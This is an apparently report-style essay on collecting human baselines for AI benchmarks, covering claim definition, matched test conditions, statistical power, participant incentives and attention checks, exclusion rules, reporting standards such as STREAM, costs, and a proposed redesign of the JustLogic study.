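Before collecting a human baseline, researchers should write down the claim it has to support, because that claim determines whom to test and which number to report.

| Claim | People to test | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| People can solve these questions | A few people per question | Share of questions that at least two people solve |
| The model beats typical adults | A broad sample of adults fluent in the test's language | Average, with the spread of scores |
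| The model could replace our crowdworkers | Those workers, under their usual conditions | Average, with cost |
| The model is at expert level | Specialists, each answering in their own field | Average for each field |
| The model beats the best people | Top scorers from an earlier round | Their average on new questions |

The last row needs new questions because people who come top on a short test are partly lucky, as JustLogic's four perfect scores showed.

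In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues reported that their image-classification software surpassed human-level performance, but the human level came from a single person. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite this as a claim that generalized far beyond its sample. They also advise against testing members of the research team, who may have their own ideas about how to do the task.

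"Expert" is a particularly vague description of a sample. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want researchers to state each expert group's field and its members' education or professional experience. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers often treat expert performance as a warning threshold in these tests, so it matters a lot who the experts were.

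### Giving people and models the same test

People and models should answer the same questions, because overall scores can give the wrong idea of which model has the clearer lead over people. On the 42 JustLogic questions that people answered, Chen and colleagues found that only DeepSeek R1's lead was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although GPT-5.5 has a higher overall score. DeepSeek R1 presumably did unusually well on those 42 questions.

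Cowley and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are so hard or frustrating that people would give up. This keeps participants engaged but raises the human average. The models then have to be scored on only the remaining questions, so the comparison no longer covers the whole benchmark.

Humans and models should be given the same answer format as well as the same questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe two versions of a virology test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, on a slightly different set of questions, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The experts also had to identify every correct answer, so comparing their score with 59% would overstate the models' performance relative to theirs.

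Instructions are harder to match, because the same words may not help people and models equally. JustLogic's prompt for models lists the seven argument forms by name. "Reductio ad absurdum" may remind a model of a familiar pattern, but it means nothing to most adults. Giving both a plain-language prompt would be fairer, though not neutral. When Chen and colleagues removed the references to propositional logic from the prompts of four models, GPT-4o gained 1.8 points and the other three lost between 1.8 and 6.3.

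People and models should also get the same examples, tools and scoring. If the prompt contains three worked examples, people should see three. If the model can write out its reasoning, people should have scratch paper, and if it can search the web, so should they. Both should get the same number of attempts, and any scoring rule that accepts unusual but reasonable answers should apply to both.

Researchers can't fully match people and models on time and memory. A model may finish in seconds and doesn't tire, while a person who needs two minutes per question will be worn out long before question 1,050. Researchers can put similar limits on both, as Firestone suggests, but some differences can only be reduced.

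Cowley and colleagues tried this in a study of learning from a single example. Participants saw five classes of computer-generated objects, with five examples of each, then one example of a new class. They then sorted six more objects. The objects were nonsensical and the classes had letters for names, so experience and language gave people little advantage. The software could store its examples perfectly, so the researchers showed people blurry reminder images while they answered. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have matched the new object against the reminders instead of generalising from what they had learned. They describe the result as a better comparison but don't claim that the two sides were equivalent.

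### How many people?

Suppose people average 73% and a model scores 81%, roughly the gap between JustLogic's participants and DeepSeek R1. A study should have a good chance of detecting a gap that size if it is real. The usual target is 80%, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If every answer is independent, each side then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

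answers, where *p* and *q* are the two accuracies. That comes to about 430, more than three times as many as JustLogic collected from people.

One person's answers aren't independent, because careful participants tend to get more questions right than careless ones. If each person answers *m* questions, and the correlation between two answers by the same person is *r*, the human baseline needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many answers as it would if they were independent. With seven questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.6, so the baseline needs about 690 answers instead of 430, which takes 99 people.

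The number rises steeply as the gap narrows. Here are the requirements if people average 73%:

| Model's score | Answers per side, if independent | Answers from people | People, at seven answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90 | 145 | 21 |
| 81% | 430 | 690 | 99 |
| 78% | 1,160 | 1,850 | 265 |
| 75% | 7,550 | 12,080 | 1,725 |

Without a pilot, the correlation can only be guessed. The scores of JustLogic's 18 participants imply a correlation of about 0.06, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from zero to about a third. If it were a third, the number of people required in the 81% row would rise from 99 to 185.

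Model answers are much cheaper than human answers. Chen and colleagues paid between $0.0003 and about $0.26 per question, so they could run even GPT-5.5 on the full test for under $300. If the model answers all 1,050 questions and people answer a random selection of them, about 68 people would be enough to detect the eight-point gap.

### Why the questions count as a sample too

Suppose 99 people all answer the same seven questions. Their average will show very precisely how hard those seven are, but another seven might be much easier, and testing more people on the same questions won't reduce that uncertainty. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for 99 people with seven answers each. It assumes a standard deviation of 14 points for people's ability, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.1, and 20 points for question difficulty.

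| Different questions used | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 7 | ±15 points |
| 42 | ±7 points |
| 231 | ±5 points |
| 693 | ±4 points |

To account for error from the choice of both people and questions, a researcher can repeatedly resample both and measure how much the average changes, or fit a statistical model with a separate term for each person and each question. JustLogic publishes two intervals, neither of which was computed by resampling the questions. When people and models answer the same questions, part of the error from question selection cancels out in the comparison, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

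Even a careful study can underestimate its uncertainty. Cowley and colleagues collected responses from 134 MTurk workers, with 50 people answering each of 200 trials. On hard trials with familiar classes, people averaged 71.9%, with a 95% interval from 71.4% to 72.4%. It would take about 31,000 independent answers to produce an interval that narrow. But if the workers' abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of these 134 workers alone would add a margin of 1.7 points either way. The published interval probably describes how well those workers did, and is too narrow for a claim about people in general.

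### Getting people to try

#### Pay and bonuses

Fair pay is an ethical requirement. Platforms usually pay per task, so researchers need a pilot to work out a fair fee. Cowley and colleagues timed pilot participants, took a low estimate of how many trials someone could finish in an hour, and set the fee to give roughly $15 an hour.

Unlike a flat fee, bonuses for correct answers reward accuracy, but small ones can lower scores. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions of the kind found in IQ tests. Students with no bonus got about 28 right. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, around three US cents, got 23. Bonuses of one or three shekels raised the score to 34 or 35. The trivial sum may have made the students see the test as badly paid work.

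The structure of a bonus can also reduce effort. ARC-AGI-3's equal bonuses encouraged people to skip hard games, and the detective study's prize for the top scorer may have discouraged the other players. A bonus for each correct answer, with more for longer questions, avoids both problems.

#### Practice and checks

Practice with feedback can correct misunderstandings, such as the idea that "uncertain" means "I'm not sure". There is less evidence that it improves reasoning. QuALITY's workers improved over several rounds, but they were practising skimming. On JustLogic, people would quickly learn from feedback to answer "uncertain" whenever the statement is missing from the paragraph, so it is safer to give participants only as much practice as the models get.

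A comprehension check at the start shows whether people understand the task, and attention checks later on show whether they are still reading. The best attention checks look like real questions. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) asked crowdworkers what an employee should do when a company rule conflicts with a business goal. They mixed in dummy cases that told workers which option to choose, and discarded every response from anyone who failed. They concluded that the remaining answers reflected deliberate decisions, but that is too strong, because noticing an instruction takes much less thought than weighing up a dilemma.

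Separating guessers from careful people also takes several checks. Someone who guesses passes a three-option check a third of the time. A guesser passes all three of three such checks 4% of the time, but a careful person who passes each one 95% of the time fails at least one in 14% of sessions. Allowing one mistake keeps over 99% of careful people, but also 26% of guessers.

#### Asking for reasons

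The most promising remedy may be to make people justify their answers. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had MTurk workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. When judgments were reduced to relevant or not relevant, individual accuracy was 80% with the excerpts and 65% without them. The accuracy calculation didn't use the excerpts, so the gain came from asking for them.

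Asking for an excerpt added surprisingly little time. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with an excerpt and 27 without. Kutlu and colleagues suspect that making up a plausible excerpt for a random answer is at least as much work as doing the task properly. They also point out that both versions paid five cents, so some workers may have avoided the one that looked longer. If those workers were less patient, their absence explains part of the improvement.

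The method would need changing for JustLogic, which tests deduction rather than the judging of web pages. Asking people which premises they used wouldn't reveal much, because a "true" answer always depends on every premise in the paragraph. Asking for an intermediate conclusion would be better. In the question about fairways and doors, for example, someone who writes "fairways are not lawns" has clearly done the first step.

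Writing down a reason may also help participants think. If so, it changes the task as well as how much effort they make. That seems fair when the models write out their reasoning too.

#### Supervision and chatbots

Supervised sessions are the surest way to keep participants from using chatbots, but people may still rush, as some ARC-AGI-3 participants did while staff watched them in person. Supervised sessions also cost more and limit the sample to people who live nearby and are free to attend. Cowley and colleagues wanted the extra control of an in-person study but didn't have the resources to run one.

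In the crowd-work study mentioned earlier, asking online participants not to use chatbots and blocking copy and paste only halved chatbot use, and neither measure stops someone from photographing the screen. If an important claim will depend on the baseline, a sensible compromise is to test most people online and a smaller group in person with the same questions. Much higher scores online would suggest chatbot use, and much lower scores would suggest carelessness.

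### Deciding whom to exclude

Researchers should publish their exclusion rules before they see any scores. The rules should specify which failures exclude a participant, which exclude only an answer, and how to handle participants who quit partway through. Otherwise it is too easy to choose a response-time cutoff that produces the expected result.

The exclusion rules should also not remove people for being bad at the task. An easy logic question is a poor attention check on a logic test, because people who find logic very hard will fail it, and they belong in an average of typical adults. An instruction hidden in a premise is a better check because it tests reading without testing deduction.

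Reporting the average with and without exclusions lets readers judge how much the exclusion rules changed the result. Suppose 120 people average 73%, and the 102 who pass the checks average 77%. The 18 excluded people must have averaged about 50%. That is well above chance on a three-option test, so at least some of them were probably doing more than clicking at random.

### What to report

A good report states where the participants came from, who was eligible, what they were paid, what instructions and tools they had, whether they could reread the text, and how much time they were allowed and how much they used. It also lists any exclusions and every participant's score, since an average can hide two very different groups.

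Most published baselines fall well short of this standard. In *HumanVQA*'s audit, 47 of the 49 baselines included a numerical score, but few included enough detail to repeat the study.

The most useful data to release are each participant's answer to each question and how long each answer took. Other researchers can then recalculate the score for a different mix of questions, try another exclusion rule or look for signs of skimming. They could have used such data to check the suspicion about JustLogic's fast participants.

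If researchers publish a benchmark's questions, models may learn them in training. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that revealing a benchmark's procedures makes it more valid, but revealing its items makes it less so. Researchers can still release answers by labelling them with question numbers and keeping the wording of the questions private.

#### Cowley's framework and STREAM

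In their framework, Cowley and colleagues explain how to run a fair study. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what a developer should disclose about one. Each STREAM criterion has two levels, a minimum and full credit.

| | Cowley and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Recruit enough suitable people from outside the team | Minimum: number and qualifications. Full credit: recruitment |
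| Questions | Match them between people and models | Full credit: disclose any differences |
| Time | Record and analyse it | Minimum: time allowed. Full credit: time typically spent |
| Effort | Fair pay, checks and a pilot | Full credit: incentives and any signs of poor motivation |
| Uncertainty | Report variation between people | Full credit: a measure such as a confidence interval |
| No human baseline | Not covered | Minimum: explain why and give another reference point |

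A poor baseline could earn full credit under STREAM if the developer described it honestly, because STREAM is designed to grade the reporting and leave readers to judge the study. However, its baseline criteria don't cover exclusion rules or answers to individual questions, and readers can't check the average without them. Cowley and colleagues set a better example by releasing their experimental data.

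Breaking down the results can be important because a single average can hide the main finding. In the object-sorting study, people scored about the same on hard trials whether a class was familiar (71.9%) or new (70.4%). The software did better than people on familiar classes (79.6%) but much worse on new ones (36.7%).

#### How model reports measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also worked on STREAM, applied it to reports on three models from spring 2025. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to one test. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best results in the other reports were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these scores reflect common practice rather than compliance with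 the standard.

Reporting of human baselines was incomplete. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Readers need both to tell whether a model really outperforms humans.

Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added the missing expert scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison isn't fully matched, because the experts' virology score comes from the harder answer format.

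### Is a good baseline worth the trouble?

#### Cost

If ordinary adults can take the test online, the cost is modest. Paying 99 people $24 an hour for 20 minutes each comes to about $800, before platform fees and bonuses. In-person studies cost much more. At $115 to $140 per person, ARC-AGI-3's 486 participants would have cost $56,000 to $68,000 before bonuses, if each came once.

Experts are also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented study in which 15 experts are each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours. Paying them could cost up to $24,000 in a real study, and the invented result still has a margin of error of about 10 points.

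A laboratory that can't afford this can make a narrower claim, use a baseline that someone else collected under matching conditions, or report no baseline. STREAM accepts high cost as a reason for having no baseline, but full credit requires supporting details, such as a rough estimate of the cost. That seems right, because a missing baseline does less damage than one that comes from a hasty test of three colleagues and is cited for years.

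#### Scarce experts

As models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and few people can write such questions. Esposito and Zhang argue that this makes good benchmarks increasingly expensive to replace. In their mathematical model, the cost rises ever faster with difficulty, but they assume this instead of deriving it. Their labour-market data come from micro1, a platform that supplies expert workers. The argument is mainly about writing questions, but the same shortage makes it hard to find people to answer them.

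Asking each expert more questions reduces the margin of error only up to a limit. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.1, one expert's answers never provide more information than ten independent answers, however many questions they answer. Ten experts therefore provide at most as much information as 100 independent answers, which leaves a margin of error of at least about 9 points around an average of 65%. A study with only ten experts should publish each expert's score and avoid claims about small gaps.

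#### Models that are already ahead

The precision of a human baseline matters little when a model is far ahead of people. If people score 60% and a model scores 97%, a baseline that is wrong by 10 points doesn't change the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues accept this as a reason to leave out human scores, provided that less capable models already score well above experts and the developer offers another comparison. They warn that comparing each model only with the previous one can hide how capable models have become overall.

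The best time to test people is when the benchmark is released, before models reach the range where the human score matters most. Waiting to see whether a baseline will be needed is risky because baselines get harder to collect over time. A participant who secretly consults a chatbot today gets better answers than one who did so in 2025, so cheating pushes the human average closer to the model's score.

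### Redesigning the JustLogic study

A better study for JustLogic might test the claim that a named model is more accurate at propositional deduction than adults who are fluent in English and have had brief instructions. Its main figure would then be a human average, and it wouldn't need a human ceiling.

#### Fixing the questions

The questions have to change first, because a rule that only matches words can score 72%. The "uncertain" statements should use content from the paragraph, so that people can't spot them by what is missing. For example:

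- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- Fertilizers contain phosphorus.

Statement: relics are artifacts.

The answer is "uncertain", because fertilizers could contain phosphorus for some other reason. As Chen and colleagues note, this kind of change would not remove the clue from stock phrases, so the generator should use those phrases equally often for all three answers. It should also make half of the conclusions denials, up from 30%, so a denial is no longer a hint that the answer is "false".

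The existing truth-table checker can then verify the answers. Before paying participants, the researchers should run the word-matching rules on the new questions and keep revising the questions until the rules score close to one third.

#### The test

The plan uses 120 people and 420 questions, 60 at each of seven proof sizes. Each person answers one question of each size, and two people answer each question.

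| | Original study | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 120 |
| Different questions | 42 | 420 |
| Answers | 126 | 840 |
| Approximate margin of error | ±11 points | ±4 points |

The margins use the same assumptions as the earlier table. If the model answers the same 420 questions once each, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap.

People and models get the same plain-language instructions and three worked examples, which explain what "uncertain" means and that "if" doesn't mean "only if". The statement appears above the premises, and both stay on the screen. People may use scratch paper and take as long as they like. They write a few words about why they chose each answer, just as the models write out their reasoning.

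#### Effort and exclusions

A pilot with 20 people helps set the fee and gives a first estimate of the average score, which may no longer be near 73% because the questions have changed. At $24 an hour, a 20-minute session would cost $8 per person.

Removing the shortcut also makes it cheaper to reward careful work. If skimmers get only a third of the questions right, the bonus needed per correct answer falls from the earlier $1.45 to about 60 cents for a short question. A long question that takes twice the extra time needs a bonus of about $1.20. With an average accuracy of 73%, fees and bonuses for 120 people come to about $1,500, and the pilot adds around $250.

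The test includes three extra items, each with an instruction in the middle of its paragraph to choose a particular answer. Before the study starts, the researchers publish a rule that excludes anyone who fails two of the three, or who answers three or more real questions in less than 40% of the minimum reading time. They report the average with and without the excluded participants.

A separate group of 40 people answers only questions of size seven and sees each paragraph for ten seconds, at most half the time needed to read it. If this group scores near 33% and the main group scores much higher on questions of that size, the main group's score can't have come mostly from skimming.

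Suppose the main group averages 73% and the model scores 89% on the same questions. The model would clearly outperform this population. If better conditions raise the human average to 85%, the remaining four-point gap would be too small for this study to detect reliably, and the researchers would need about 250 people.
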